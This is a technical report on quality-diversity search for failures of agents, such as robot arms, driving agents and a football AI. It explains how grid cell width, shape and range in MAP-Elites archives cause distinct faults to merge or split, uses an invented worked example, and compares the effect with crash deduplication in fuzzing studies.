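# Cell size, cell shape and number of axes in quality-diversity archives of failures

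## What a failure archive is and how it is filled

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that return many good solutions that differ in ways the user cares about, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns one. Roboticists have used it, for example, to find the many gaits a six-legged robot needs to walk in any direction. It can also find failures. A tester keeps an agent unchanged (an agent is a program that chooses actions, such as one that drives a car), lets the search vary the simulated situation around it, and scores each situation by how badly the agent does. The search returns a collection of failures arranged on a map called an archive.

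Testers need a search because there are far too many combinations of conditions to simulate them all. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a robot arm that helps a person steam vegetables. The person empties the pot into the sink and the robot puts it back on the stove, which goes well in a user study. In a home where the stove is far from the sink, the user forgets to empty the pot, and the arm hits its torque limit while reaching out with the full pot and drops it. The accident requires both the distant stove and the user's mistake.

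Searching for the single worst combination seldom gives a useful answer. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, studied a robot arm that a person steers by joystick while the robot infers which bottle the person wants and helps to reach it. The worst case is a person who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find and unlikely to happen. Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how noisy the steering can get before the robot fails, and how far apart two bottles must be for the robot to tell which one the person wants. Answering such questions requires failures from many different conditions.

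A search that rewards only severity also tends to return near-copies. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, 2026) searched for simulated environments in which robot controllers fail. The controllers turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers compared a quality-diversity search with CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution toward those that score well. On two of three controllers, CMA-ES with failure rate as its only goal found about as many hard environments as the quality-diversity search, but they clustered around a few configurations.

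The difference mattered when they trained the controllers further on the controllers' own successful runs in the hard environments. On environments held back from the CMA-ES search, the controller OpenVLA-OFT then succeeded in 75.8% of trials after training on data from the diverse search and in 48.3% after training on data from CMA-ES. The strongest controller did better on that test set with the CMA-ES data, succeeding in 69.2% of trials, compared with 58.0% with data from the diverse search.

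### Severity, descriptor and cell

The user defines what counts as a different failure through two functions. The first returns the severity, a number for how badly the agent did, which general quality-diversity papers call fitness, quality or objective. The second returns the descriptor, a number or vector that records how the failure happened or what it looked like, which some papers call a measure or behaviour characteristic. For the dropped pot, Nikolaidis uses the negative of task performance as the severity, and his descriptor records how rationally the user behaved and how far the pot was from the stove. The accident has a low value for rationality and a high value for distance.

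The descriptor space is the set of all possible descriptor values, with one axis for each number in the descriptor. The search divides this whole space into cells, and this division is called a tessellation. In each cell, the archive keeps only the most severe failure found so far, called the cell's elite. The simplest tessellation is a grid that cuts each axis into equal intervals. Alternatives include Voronoi tessellations, which assign each point to the cell with the nearest centre.

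The tester can usually measure the descriptor but not set it directly. The search controls the scenario's parameters, such as where the bottles stand or how the simulated person moves, and the result's cell is often known only after the run. Mouret and Clune (2015), who described the standard algorithm in detail in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that it would be unnecessary if one could step through descriptor space at will, because one could then visit every cell.

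### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune called their algorithm MAP-Elites, for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. In their example, it searches for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight. If the score is severity instead of speed, it searches for the worst failure at each combination of descriptor values.

It starts with an empty archive and a batch of random scenarios. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used 100 of these out of a total of 10,000. The program runs the agent in each one and files the result in its cell; where several land in the same cell, only the most severe stays. After that it repeats six steps until the budget runs out:

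1. Pick a filled cell at random, each with the same chance, and take its elite.
2. Alter a copy of that scenario slightly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis added random noise to the positions of the bottles, with a standard deviation of one centimetre.
3. Run the agent in the altered scenario.
4. Compute the severity and the descriptor from the run.
5. Find the cell in which the descriptor lies.
6. If the cell is empty, or its elite is less severe than the new failure, store the new one there. Otherwise discard it.

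In step 6, scenarios compete only within their own cell, so a mild failure in an otherwise empty part of the map survives even if many worse ones exist elsewhere. It can also serve as the starting point for new scenarios. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in an experiment on small neural networks. Most elites came from a parent nearby in descriptor space, but whole lineages crossed large parts of the map. Mouret and Clune take this as evidence that elites in one region act as stepping stones to another.

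Where the agent or the simulator behaves randomly, one run gives only a rough estimate of severity. Because step 6 never re-evaluates an elite, a scenario that scored as severe by chance can keep its cell for the rest of the search. The usual remedy is to run each scenario several times and average the results. Zhao and colleagues used four runs per environment.

The definition of severity determines what a filled cell means, so readers should check it before interpreting a reported count. *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) alters the path of one car in recorded traffic to endanger the car under test. A collision with the tested car scores 1 and a collision with any other car scores 0. If nothing collides, the score is the exponential of minus the closest distance between the two cars, about 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.05 at distance 3. A near miss can therefore fill a cell. In the lane-change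 scene, the elites had a mean severity of 0.627. Since a crash with the tested car scores 1 and no score is negative, at most 63% of the filled cells, on average, can have held such a crash.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) searched for failures of TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play simulated football. It measured severity by regret, which is how much better a reference player did than TiZero from the same starting position. This score leaves out hopeless situations. The search found own goals, poor handling of the offside rule and weak play near the opponent's goal. The archive divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and kept a separate map for each of 51 reference players. One ball position can therefore contribute up to 51 elites, so a count of elites would overstate how many kinds of position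 TiZero plays badly.

### Coverage and QD score

Two numbers summarise an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a failure. The QD score is the sum of the severities of all elites, so it rises when the search fills a new cell and also when it finds a worse failure for a cell it has already filled. With *M* cells in all, *F* of them filled, and *s*(1) to *s*(*F*) the severities of the elites:

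coverage = *F* / *M*

QD score = *s*(1) + *s*(2) + … + *s*(*F*)

These remain the standard measures. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) reports them together with the highest score in the archive. An empty cell adds 0 to the sum, so severity should never be negative, or a newly found failure would lower the total. A score such as the negative of task performance needs a constant added first to keep it from falling below 0.

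Papers use different denominators for coverage. Fontaine and Nikolaidis divide by the total number of cells, while Mouret and Clune divide by the number that can be filled. A cell may be empty because no scenario leads to it or because the search missed it. Huang and colleagues found scenarios for 56.5% of 4,000 cells in a scene with a car turning across traffic. They suspect that many of the remaining cells are unreachable. For example, no other car starts near the front of the tested car, so an early head-on collision is extremely hard to produce.

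The QD score combines the number of filled cells with the severity of the failures, so it helps to look at the two separately. One of Fontaine and Nikolaidis's archives divided the distance between bottles into 25 intervals and the user's rationality into 101, giving 2,525 cells. Severity was the time the robot needed, capped at 10 seconds. The table below shows the results after 10,000 runs, with the QD score divided by the number of filled cells in the last column.

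| Search | Coverage | QD score | Mean severity of an elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22.3% | 3,464 | about 6.2 s |
| CMA-ES | 24.8% | 4,540 | about 7.3 s |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 10,128 | about 6.4 s |

MAP-Elites has by far the highest QD score because it filled many more cells, although the average elite from CMA-ES was more severe. The averages are well below the 10-second cap that marks a failure to reach the bottle, so much of each archive consists of scenarios in which the robot succeeded, sometimes quickly.

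An elite records only one bad run, but a developer wants to know the cause. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed elites from different regions of their maps. In one, the person steered erratically and the robot went to the wrong bottle. In another, the person steered almost perfectly, but one bottle stood behind the other and the robot stopped at the first. Both failures had the same two causes. A term in the robot's cost function assigned a low cost to reaching any nearby bottle, and the simulated person's commands grew weak close to each waypoint on the path, so the robot's own pull toward the wrong bottle could cancel them. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the cost term, the robot reached the right bottle in both cases. This report calls an underlying cause that a repair would remove a fault. One fault can produce many failures, and those failures can lie far apart on the map.

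### Ten invented failures

Suppose that a test of a driving agent has produced ten failures. Later sections reuse this invented example. The descriptor has two axes, the car's speed and its lateral offset, meaning how far it had strayed sideways from its proper line. Both axes and severity are scaled from 0 to 1. Each failure is also labelled with the true fault behind it, A, B, C or D, a label that a real test would not provide.

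| Failure | Speed | Lateral offset | Severity | Result in a 5 by 5 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.7 | elite |
| A2 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.9 | elite |
| A3 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.6 | elite |
| A4 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.8 | loses to A2 |
| B1 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.9 | elite |
| B2 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.8 | loses to B1 |
| B3 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.7 | loses to B1 |
| B4 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.6 | elite |
| C1 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 1.0 | elite |
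| D1 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.5 | loses to A2 |

A grid with five intervals per axis has 25 cells, each 0.2 wide and 0.2 high. In the grid below, speed runs from left to right and lateral offset from bottom to top.

| Offset | Speed 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | | | | | |
| 0.6–0.8 | | | B1 (0.9) | B4 (0.6) | |
| 0.4–0.6 | | | | | |
| 0.2–0.4 | A1 (0.7) | A2 (0.9) | | | |
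| 0–0.2 | | A3 (0.6) | | | C1 (1.0) |

Six cells hold a failure. Coverage is 6 out of 25, or 24%, and the QD score is 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 4.7. A tester who reads this archive would report six distinct failures, although the agent has four faults and the archive shows only three of them. Fault A takes up three cells because its failures lie around a point where grid cells meet, with A1 just left of a boundary and A3 just below one. Fault D is missing because its only failure shares a cell with A2 and A4, and A2 is more severe.

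The order in which the ten arrive doesn't affect the final result, because each cell keeps its most severe failure, but it does matter while a search is running. If D1 had come first, it would have held the cell until A4 or A2 arrived, and step 1 could have picked it as a parent in the meantime.

### Counting and steering

The grid served two purposes in this example, one of which was to count failures. Its boundaries determine whether two failures count as one or two, so a different grid laid over the same ten failures can give a different total. *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, a survey of the field by Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), describes this as a resolution that the user sets, a tolerance within which two descriptors count as the same type of solution.

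The archive's other job is to steer the search, which picks the parents of new scenarios from the elites. With the archive above, the next parent comes from fault A with probability 3/6, from fault B with probability 2/6, from fault C with probability 1/6, and never from fault D. The search found one scenario that exposed fault D but discarded it, so it will meet that fault again only if a changed copy of some other failure happens to trigger it. The number of filled cells also matters, because the chance of picking any particular elite shrinks as the collection grows, as Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues note.

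Some newer methods use the cells more directly to guide the search. When their search stalls, Huang and colleagues restart it from an elite, preferring elites with many empty cells around them. Zhao and colleagues reward a new environment by how far its failure rate exceeds its cell's threshold, which rises as hard environments accumulate in that cell.

A tester who logs every run, including the discarded ones, can later lay a new grid over the log and count again without simulating anything. Recounting cannot undo the original grid's effect on the search, because the log contains only the runs to which that grid led it.

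## How cell width decides which failures merge and which split

Wide cells tend to merge failures from different faults, and narrow cells tend to split failures from one fault across several cells. Merging can remove a fault from the archive, as it did with fault D in the 5 by 5 grid. Splitting inflates the total number of faults counted, as it did with fault A.

### The ten failures at four resolutions

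The table below compares four grids over the same ten failures. The grids have 2, 5, 10 and 50 intervals per axis, so their cells are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02 wide. For each fault, the table gives the number of cells whose elite comes from that fault.

| | 2 by 2 | 5 by 5 | 10 by 10 | 50 by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A (4 failures) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fault B (4 failures) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Fault C (1 failure) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
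| Fault D (1 failure) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Filled cells | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Faults with an elite | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The 2 by 2 grid gives the true number of faults only because two errors cancel. Its boundary at speed 0.5 separates B1, at 0.48, from the other three failures of fault B, which adds one to the count. D1 shares a cell with all four failures of fault A, and the archive keeps A2 instead, which subtracts one. A tester who knew that the agent had four faults and compared only totals would pick this as the best of the four grids and miss fault D.

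On a 10 by 10 grid, fault D appears because a cell boundary at speed 0.3 happens to fall between A4, at 0.27, and D1, at 0.31. On a 50 by 50 grid, every failure has its own cell, so the count is just the number of failures in the log.

For the same agent and the same failures, successively finer grids also lower coverage from 100% to 24%, 9% and 0.4%, and raise the QD score from 3.6 to 4.7, 6.7 and 7.5.

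Merges and splits can cancel in a total, so it helps to score them separately where the true faults are known. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) does this for software crashes with two standard measures of grouping. Merges lower purity, which is the share of failures that belong to the most common fault in their cell. Splits lower inverse purity, which is the share of failures that lie in the cell holding the most failures from their fault.

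| | 2 by 2 | 5 by 5 | 10 by 10 | 50 by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse purity | 90% | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Neither measure means much alone, because purity is 100% when every failure has its own cell, and inverse purity is 100% when all failures share one cell. Both also weight a fault by how many failures it produced. Losing fault D lowers purity by 10 points here because D1 is one of ten failures; in a log of a thousand failures, it would lower purity by a tenth of a point. Herter and colleagues therefore also score each fault separately. Its overcounting score is the number of cells that contain any of its failures, minus one. Its undercounting score is the number of other faults that share a cell with it. In the 5 by 5 grid, fault A has an overcounting score of 2 and an undercounting score of 1, and fault D has scores of 0 and 1.

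### The chance that two failures share a cell

Whether two nearby failures share a cell depends on the cell width and on where the boundaries lie. To separate these effects, suppose the whole grid shifts sideways by a random amount, drawn uniformly between 0 and one cell width.

Take one axis first, with cells of width *w* and two failures that differ by *d*. They share an interval unless a boundary falls between them. Boundaries recur every *w*, so if *d* is at least *w*, some boundary always falls in the gap. If *d* is smaller than *w*, at most one boundary can fall there, and since it is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of length *w*, it lands in the gap with probability *d*/*w*. So:

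chance of sharing an interval = 1 − *d*/*w* if *d* < *w*, and 0 otherwise

On a grid with several axes, two failures share a cell only if they share an interval on every axis. If the shifts are independent, the chances multiply. With two axes, and both differences smaller than the widths:

chance of sharing a cell = (1 − *d*₁/*w*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*w*₂)

The result comes from outside quality-diversity search. Rahimi and Recht used it in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* to speed up learning algorithms that compare every pair of data points. They laid many randomly shifted grids over the data and estimated how similar two points are by counting how often they fell into the same bin.

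Under the formula, two failures from different faults can be more likely to share a cell than two from the same fault. In the example, A4 and D1 come from different faults and differ by 0.04 in speed and 0.02 in lateral offset. A1 and A4 come from the same fault and differ by 0.09 in speed and 0.04 in lateral offset. At a width of 0.2, the first pair shares a cell with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second with probability 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44.

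| Cell width | A4 and D1 (different faults) | A1 and A4 (same fault) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The pair from different faults is more likely to merge than the pair from the same fault at every cell width where either can merge. It is closer on both axes, so each factor in its merge probability is larger, even if the two axes have different cell widths. Narrowing the cells makes this worse. The pair from different faults is about 1.2 times as likely to merge as the other pair at a width of 0.5, and 8 times as likely at 0.1.

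The first column gives the share of grid positions that hide fault D. D1 is the mildest failure in the set, so the archive loses it whenever it shares a cell with any failure of fault A. A4 lies between D1 and the other three failures of fault A on both axes, so any rectangular cell that contains D1 and one of those three also contains A4. At a width of 0.1, 48% of grid positions hide fault D. The 10 by 10 grid in the first table found it because a cell boundary happened to fall between D1 and A4.

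The same reasoning applies to a group of failures, which stays in one cell when no boundary cuts through its range. Fault A spans 0.09 in speed and 0.07 in offset. Ideally the grid would keep all of fault A in one cell and put D1 in another. With square cells, the best width for this is 0.18, which keeps fault A whole in about 31% of grid positions. In 14% of all positions, fault A is whole but shares its cell with D1, so the grid succeeds in the remaining 17%. The best rectangular grid divides only speed, into intervals of 0.13, and succeeds in 31% of positions.

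Averaging over many widths does not solve the problem, because averaging over grids can only reproduce distances that the descriptor already contains. Rahimi and Recht also drew the width at random, and *On Bochner's and Polya's Characterizations of Positive-Definite Kernels* (2016) extends the method to any distribution of widths. With the distribution that Rahimi and Recht give as their example, the chance that two failures share a cell falls exponentially with the sum of their differences on all axes. When the widths average 0.2, that chance is 0.55 for A4 and D1 and 0.27 for A1 and A4, the same order as before.

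A descriptor that records something on which these faults differ would separate them. Suppose the tester also logged how hard the car was braking, and fault A's failures all had values near 0.2 while D1 had 0.7. That difference is larger than a cell width of 0.2, so A4 and D1 could never share a cell, wherever the boundaries lay. The extra axis can also split failures of the same fault, because it multiplies the chance that two of them share a cell by a factor of at most 1. With many axes, the combined effect of these factors becomes a serious problem.

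### Crash counts checked against repaired bugs

We know the true faults in the example because we built them in. Testers of driving agents seldom have such labels, but software testers sometimes do. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and collects those that make it crash. Thousands of crashes may come from a handful of bugs, so fuzzing tools group them automatically. Where developers later fixed the bugs, researchers can check the groups against the fixes.

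Many tools group crashes by stack trace, the list of functions active at the moment of the crash. Each entry is called a frame, with the function that crashed at the top and each function's caller below it. The tool computes a short code, the stack hash, from the top few frames and treats crashes with the same hash as one bug. The trace corresponds to the descriptor, each hash to a cell, and the number of frames to the resolution, since using more frames can split a group of crashes but never join two.

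*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) gives a small example of how the number of stack frames in a hash affects which crashes are grouped together. A function called `format` corrupts some text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two different parts of the program call `format`. With three frames, the hash covers `output`, `prepare` and `format`, and all the crashes correctly count as one bug. With five frames, it also covers the callers, and the bug splits in two. With two frames, it covers only `output` and `prepare`, so a bug in any other function that passes corrupted text to `prepare` merges with the bug in `format`.

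To measure this on a real program, Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a utility that decodes names in compiled C++ programs. Their 24-hour runs produced 57,142 crashing inputs. They then built 812 versions of cxxfilt from its development history and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped crashing at a certain version, they attributed it to the bug that version fixed. They compiled the programs with tools that report memory errors even when nothing crashes, so that a change could not hide a bug by luck. They also read each relevant change to check that it fixed only one bug, and split one change into five.

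Nine repaired bugs accounted for the crashes. Stack hashes over the top three frames sorted them into 595 groups, about 66 per bug. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, counts a crash as new if it passes through a code transition that no earlier crash used, or skips one that all earlier crashes used. By that rule there were 57,044 distinct crashes, more than 6,300 per bug. A single user would see fewer, because AFL applies its rule within one run and this total adds up many runs, which may have found the same crashes again.

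The table orders the nine bugs by how many inputs triggered them. The last column gives the number of each bug's stack hashes that also occurred in crashes outside that bug's group.

| Crashing inputs | Distinct stack hashes | Hashes also found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| 568 | 1 | 0 |
| 232 | 15 | 14 |
| 228 | 9 | 7 |
| 106 | 24 | 3 |
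| 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The amount of splitting varied widely between bugs. Of two bugs with about 12,000 inputs each, one produced 159 hashes and the other 15, so dividing a hash count by a typical factor would not correct it. Merging also occurred, with about 16% of all hashes belonging to more than one group. The bug in the last row had only two inputs, and both had a hash that also occurred elsewhere. A developer who kept one input per hash could lose that bug completely, as the 5 by 5 grid lost fault D.

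Inflated counts can also change which search looks better. AFLFast, a modified AFL, produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰). When Klees and colleagues counted bugs instead, AFLFast was only slightly ahead (*p* = 0.066). These results come from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for others.

### More programs and more depths

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Igor*, compared hashes that used different numbers of frames. They labelled crashes by applying each program's known fixes one at a time and noting which crashes stopped. Two of their programs, with five and eight bugs, show the effect of adding frames to the hash.

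| Frames in the hash | tiffcp: purity | tiffcp: inverse purity | xmllint: purity | xmllint: inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 89% | 78% | 59% |
| 5 | 88% | 76% | 78% | 55% |
| 7 | 88% | 67% | 78% | 55% |
| all | 88% | 67% | 79% | 3% |

Grouping crashes by the full stack trace instead of one frame raised purity by three points on tiffcp and one point on xmllint. It lowered inverse purity by 22 points on tiffcp and 56 on xmllint, where the sample of 1,581 crashes contained 901 different traces. Some crashes from different bugs had identical full traces and so stayed in one group, and dividing the same descriptor more finely cannot separate them.

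Jiang and colleagues describe a bug in PHP that sets a pointer to an invalid address, so the program crashes in one of two functions depending on the format of the data it is reading. Because the top frame differs, a hash of any number of frames splits this bug. In their other case, two separate bugs crash inside the same memory-copying function, so a hash of one frame merges them. A tool that compares one frame makes both mistakes, and comparing more frames can fix only the merge. The PHP bug's crashes are further apart in the trace than those of the two unrelated bugs, as with A1, A4 and D1 in the example.

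Herter and colleagues ran a larger comparison of four tools on 14 programs with 50 known bugs and more than 300,000 crashing inputs. Crashwalk hashes the whole stack trace. DeFault compares which blocks of code are typical of crashing runs. Igor, by Jiang and colleagues, first looks for a shorter route to each crash and then compares the routes. GPTrace, Herter and colleagues' own tool, uses a language model to convert each trace and error report into a vector, so that similar reports lie close together, and then looks for dense clusters of vectors. The last two columns give the mean overcounting and undercounting scores per bug.

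| Tool | Purity | Inverse purity | Extra groups per bug | Other bugs sharing a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashwalk | 98% | 69% | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| DeFault | 82% | 97% | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Igor | 78% | 83% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| GPTrace | 98% | 94% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Exact matching splits heavily and rarely merges, while DeFault and Igor do the opposite. The ranking of the tools is less certain than this pattern, because Herter and colleagues had to write their own version of DeFault, and Igor did much better in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. The language model may also have seen the test programs in training, since they are well-known software. The splitting behind Crashwalk's mean is uneven, as it was in cxxfilt. Among the 32 bugs of the three worst-affected types, nine caused most of the extra groups.

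GPTrace places its boundaries in the gaps between dense clusters instead of at fixed intervals. This worked well on most programs but not on xmllint. Crashwalk sorted the crashes from xmllint's eight bugs into 825 groups with 84% purity, while GPTrace made 22 groups with 83% purity. When Herter and colleagues replaced GPTrace's language model with another, all the crashes fell into one group, which still had 79% purity because one bug caused 79% of them. Crashwalk's 825 groups were therefore five percentage points purer than a single group. Herter and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the crashes, many of which follow long paths through the program that barely differ between bugs.

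Some fuzzing tools store two hashes for each crash, one coarse and one fine, according to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field. The coarse "major" hash uses only function names and tends to group unlike crashes together. The finer "minor" hash adds line numbers and covers any number of frames. Stack hashing assumes that similar crashes come from similar bugs, and the survey reports that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had tested this directly. Results from cxxfilt, published the same year, only partly support the assumption.

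### From crashes to failures of an agent

The inflation factors from fuzzing do not transfer to a grid. Stack hashing ignores how similar two traces are, so a single changed frame puts a crash in a new group, and the number of groups has no practical limit. A grid groups nearby descriptors unless a cell boundary separates them, and its failure count cannot exceed its number of cells. The count from a 5 by 5 archive is at most 25, even after a million runs. A 50 by 50 archive has 2,500 cells, which leaves much more room for inflation.

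The merges seen in stack hashing also occur in archives, since they arise from the descriptor and not from the method of grouping. Two faults that leave the same trace, or the same speed and offset, look like one fault at any resolution. Rare faults are affected most in both settings, because they produce few failures that might land in a cell of their own. Unlike stack hashing, an archive is also biased against a fault that causes only mild failures, because a worse fault displaces it whenever the two merge.

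The procedure for finding the true number of faults also carries over in principle. The tester repairs one fault, reruns every logged failure, and attributes those that no longer occur to that fault. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did this on a small scale with their robot arm, which had an explicit cost function to edit. Further training of a learned controller can change its behaviour in many situations at once, so failures that disappear together afterwards are weaker evidence of a shared cause.

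Even in software, where a repair is a specific change to specific lines, the number of bugs depends partly on how a bug is defined. Jiang and colleagues found three officially separate vulnerabilities in char2svg, a font-rendering program, that came from one oversight. Six similar functions failed to check that data was long enough. The developers repaired five of them, repaired the sixth ten days later, and completed an unfinished part of the check after a further report. These are three bugs if counted by repair and one if counted by cause. Conversely, one official identifier in tiffcp covered two different bugs. A tester who checks a grid against known faults must first decide which of these counts the grid should reproduce.

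## Choosing the ranges and intervals of a grid

Once testers have decided which failures should count as one, they can look for a grid that reproduces that count. Mouret and Clune leave the fineness of the grid to the user's preference or the available computing power. A tester who wants to count failures needs stricter rules, which the following procedure provides:

1. Set the range of each axis from a pilot run, and decide what to do with values outside it.
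2. Set the width of the intervals on each axis. It should be larger than the spread of repeated failures from one fault, but no larger than the smallest difference that would change the repair.
3. Multiply the numbers of intervals to get the number of cells, and compare it with the number of failures the budget is likely to produce.

If the last step shows that the grid has far too many cells, the tester has to widen the intervals or remove an axis.

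### Setting the range

Some axes have natural limits and need no pilot run. When Mouret and Clune searched for soft-bodied robots, their axes were the percentages of the body that was stiff and of the available space that the body filled. In the football study, Samvelyan and colleagues used the ball's starting position, which the search set. They drew it between −0.9 and 0.9 along the pitch and between −0.4 and 0.4 across it, in the simulator's units. Their system, MADRID (2024), used 160 equal cells, as does Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

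An axis that records behaviour, such as how much a car's steering angle varies, often has no known limits. A pilot run can estimate them, but the range it gives is usually too narrow. If the pilot produces *n* failures and later failures come from the same distribution, the next failure has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of having the highest value so far and the same chance of having the lowest. It therefore falls outside the pilot's range with probability 2/(*n* + 1). After a pilot with 100 failures, that is about 2% per axis, or about 16 of the next 800 failures.

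A real search will reach more extreme values than random scenarios do, because it moves away from the region where random scenarios land. Mouret and Clune note that if most random samples fall in the centre of a map, they will rarely reach a corner, whereas MAP-Elites can approach the corner one cell at a time. A pilot should therefore include a short search as well as random scenarios, and the range should extend beyond the values the pilot finds.

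The tester can clip the remaining outliers to the nearest interval, discard them, or widen the grid. Suppose the pilot for the ten invented failures had found no value above 0.8 on either axis, so the tester lays a 4 by 4 grid from 0 to 0.8. The search then finds C1 at speed 0.91.

| Rule | Fate of C1 | Filled cells | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | enters the cell for speeds 0.6–0.8 | 6 of 16 | 38% | 4.7 |
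| Discard | lost | 5 of 16 | 31% | 3.7 |
| Widen | enters a new cell for speeds 0.8–1 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 4.7 |

Clipping keeps every failure eligible for a place, but it makes the outermost intervals open-ended. C1 landed in an empty cell, but it would have displaced a milder failure from another fault, at speed 0.7 for example, if the cell had held one. Discarding loses the most severe failure in the set and prevents the search from using it as a parent. It makes sense only where a value outside the range means that the simulation went wrong or the scenario is irrelevant. Widening loses nothing, but the number of cells grows during the search, so coverage can fall when the search finds something new.

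*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) widens the ranges of its map as results arrive. The tool looks for misread digits from a network that reads handwritten digits, and for lane departures by a driving model that steers a simulated car from camera images. It multiplies each descriptor value by a constant and rounds down to get the interval's number. For a descriptor between 0 and 1, a constant of 100 gives 100 intervals. The map begins with no cells and extends to cover each new number. If the first result lands in interval 2 on one axis and 3 on the other, the map has one cell. If another lands in 5 and 1, the map grows to cover intervals 2 to 5 and 1 to 3, or 12 cells. The interval widths stay the same, so no stored result changes cell.

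After the search, Zohdinasab and colleagues placed the results on a new grid with up to 25 intervals per axis, spanning the lowest to highest values from any run of any tool in the comparison. Sharing one grid makes the tools' counts comparable, but it also lets one extreme value set the width of every interval on its axis. Suppose a simulator glitch had added an eleventh failure, at speed 10, to the invented ten. Five intervals up to that value would each be about 2 wide, so the other ten failures would all fall into the lowest interval. A3, at speed 0.23, would then share a cell with C1, at 0.91. Testers can avoid this by ending the axis at, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles and clipping values outside that range. Whatever rule they use, they should log the original values and report how many lay outside the range.

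### Setting the width

The interval width *w* has a lower and an upper limit on each axis. Let *r* be the spread of one fault's failures (the highest value minus the lowest), and let *g* be the smallest difference between two failures that need different repairs. By the reasoning of the previous section, two failures at least *w* apart never share an interval, and a fault with *r* < *w* has all its failures in one interval with probability 1 − *r*/*w*, averaged over all boundary positions.

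Any interval width between *r* and *g* therefore separates failures that need different repairs and gives each fault some chance of falling within one interval. The best width in this range is *g*, which keeps a fault within one interval with probability 1 − *r*/*g*. This is 50% if *g* is twice *r*, and 80% if *g* is five times *r*. With two such axes, the 80% falls to 64%, because the fault must fall within one interval on both. One axis is enough to separate two faults, so an axis that does not help to tell faults apart should have very wide intervals.

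To measure *r*, the tester can rerun a failing scenario with different random seeds and small changes, and keep the failures that the same repair removes. A few repeats will understate the spread, since further repeats can only widen it. To estimate *g*, the tester needs examples of failures with different repairs, or a developer's judgement. A developer might treat crashes at 50 and 55 km/h as the same problem but look for a different cause at 120 km/h.

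No width works when *r* is larger than *g*, as with faults A and D on both speed and lateral offset. The braking axis suggested in the previous section could solve this. If fault A's braking values lay between 0.15 and 0.25 and D1's was 0.7, *r* would be 0.1 and *g* would be 0.45. Intervals 0.45 wide would always separate D1 from fault A, and would keep fault A within one braking interval in 78% of grid positions.

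The precision of the descriptor also limits the width. One of the axes that Zohdinasab and colleagues used for the driving model was the number of turns in the road. Intervals narrower than 1 on such an axis would leave some cells permanently empty. Their digit axes came from human ratings. Three of the researchers rated 630 images on five-step scales, for instance from very thin to very thick strokes. They then looked for measurable quantities that followed the ratings:

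| Property of the digit | Measured as | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | distances between separate sections of the digit | 0.90 |
| Boldness | number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Rotation | slope of a line through the digit's pixels | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | average angle of its curves | 0.05 |

They dropped smoothness because the raters often disagreed about it and no measurement captured it. For the other properties, the raters treated a difference of one step as agreement. If a difference of one step on a five-step scale does not matter to people, 25 intervals on the same property are much finer than any difference they would act on. A grid that fine can still help the search to spread out, but two neighbouring cells may hold the same kind of misbehaviour.

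The football archive also has more cells than kinds of failure. It has 8,160 cells across all its reference players, and Samvelyan and colleagues found that severity was mostly uniform among nearby ball positions. They watched the most severe entries and named 11 weaknesses. At least two of these seem to arise because TiZero's players always sprint. This makes them poor at stopping an opponent who runs slowly with the ball, and they miss easy shots that a player who slows down first would score. Because the descriptor records only where the ball starts, changing the cell width cannot group these failures together.

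### Comparing cells with the budget

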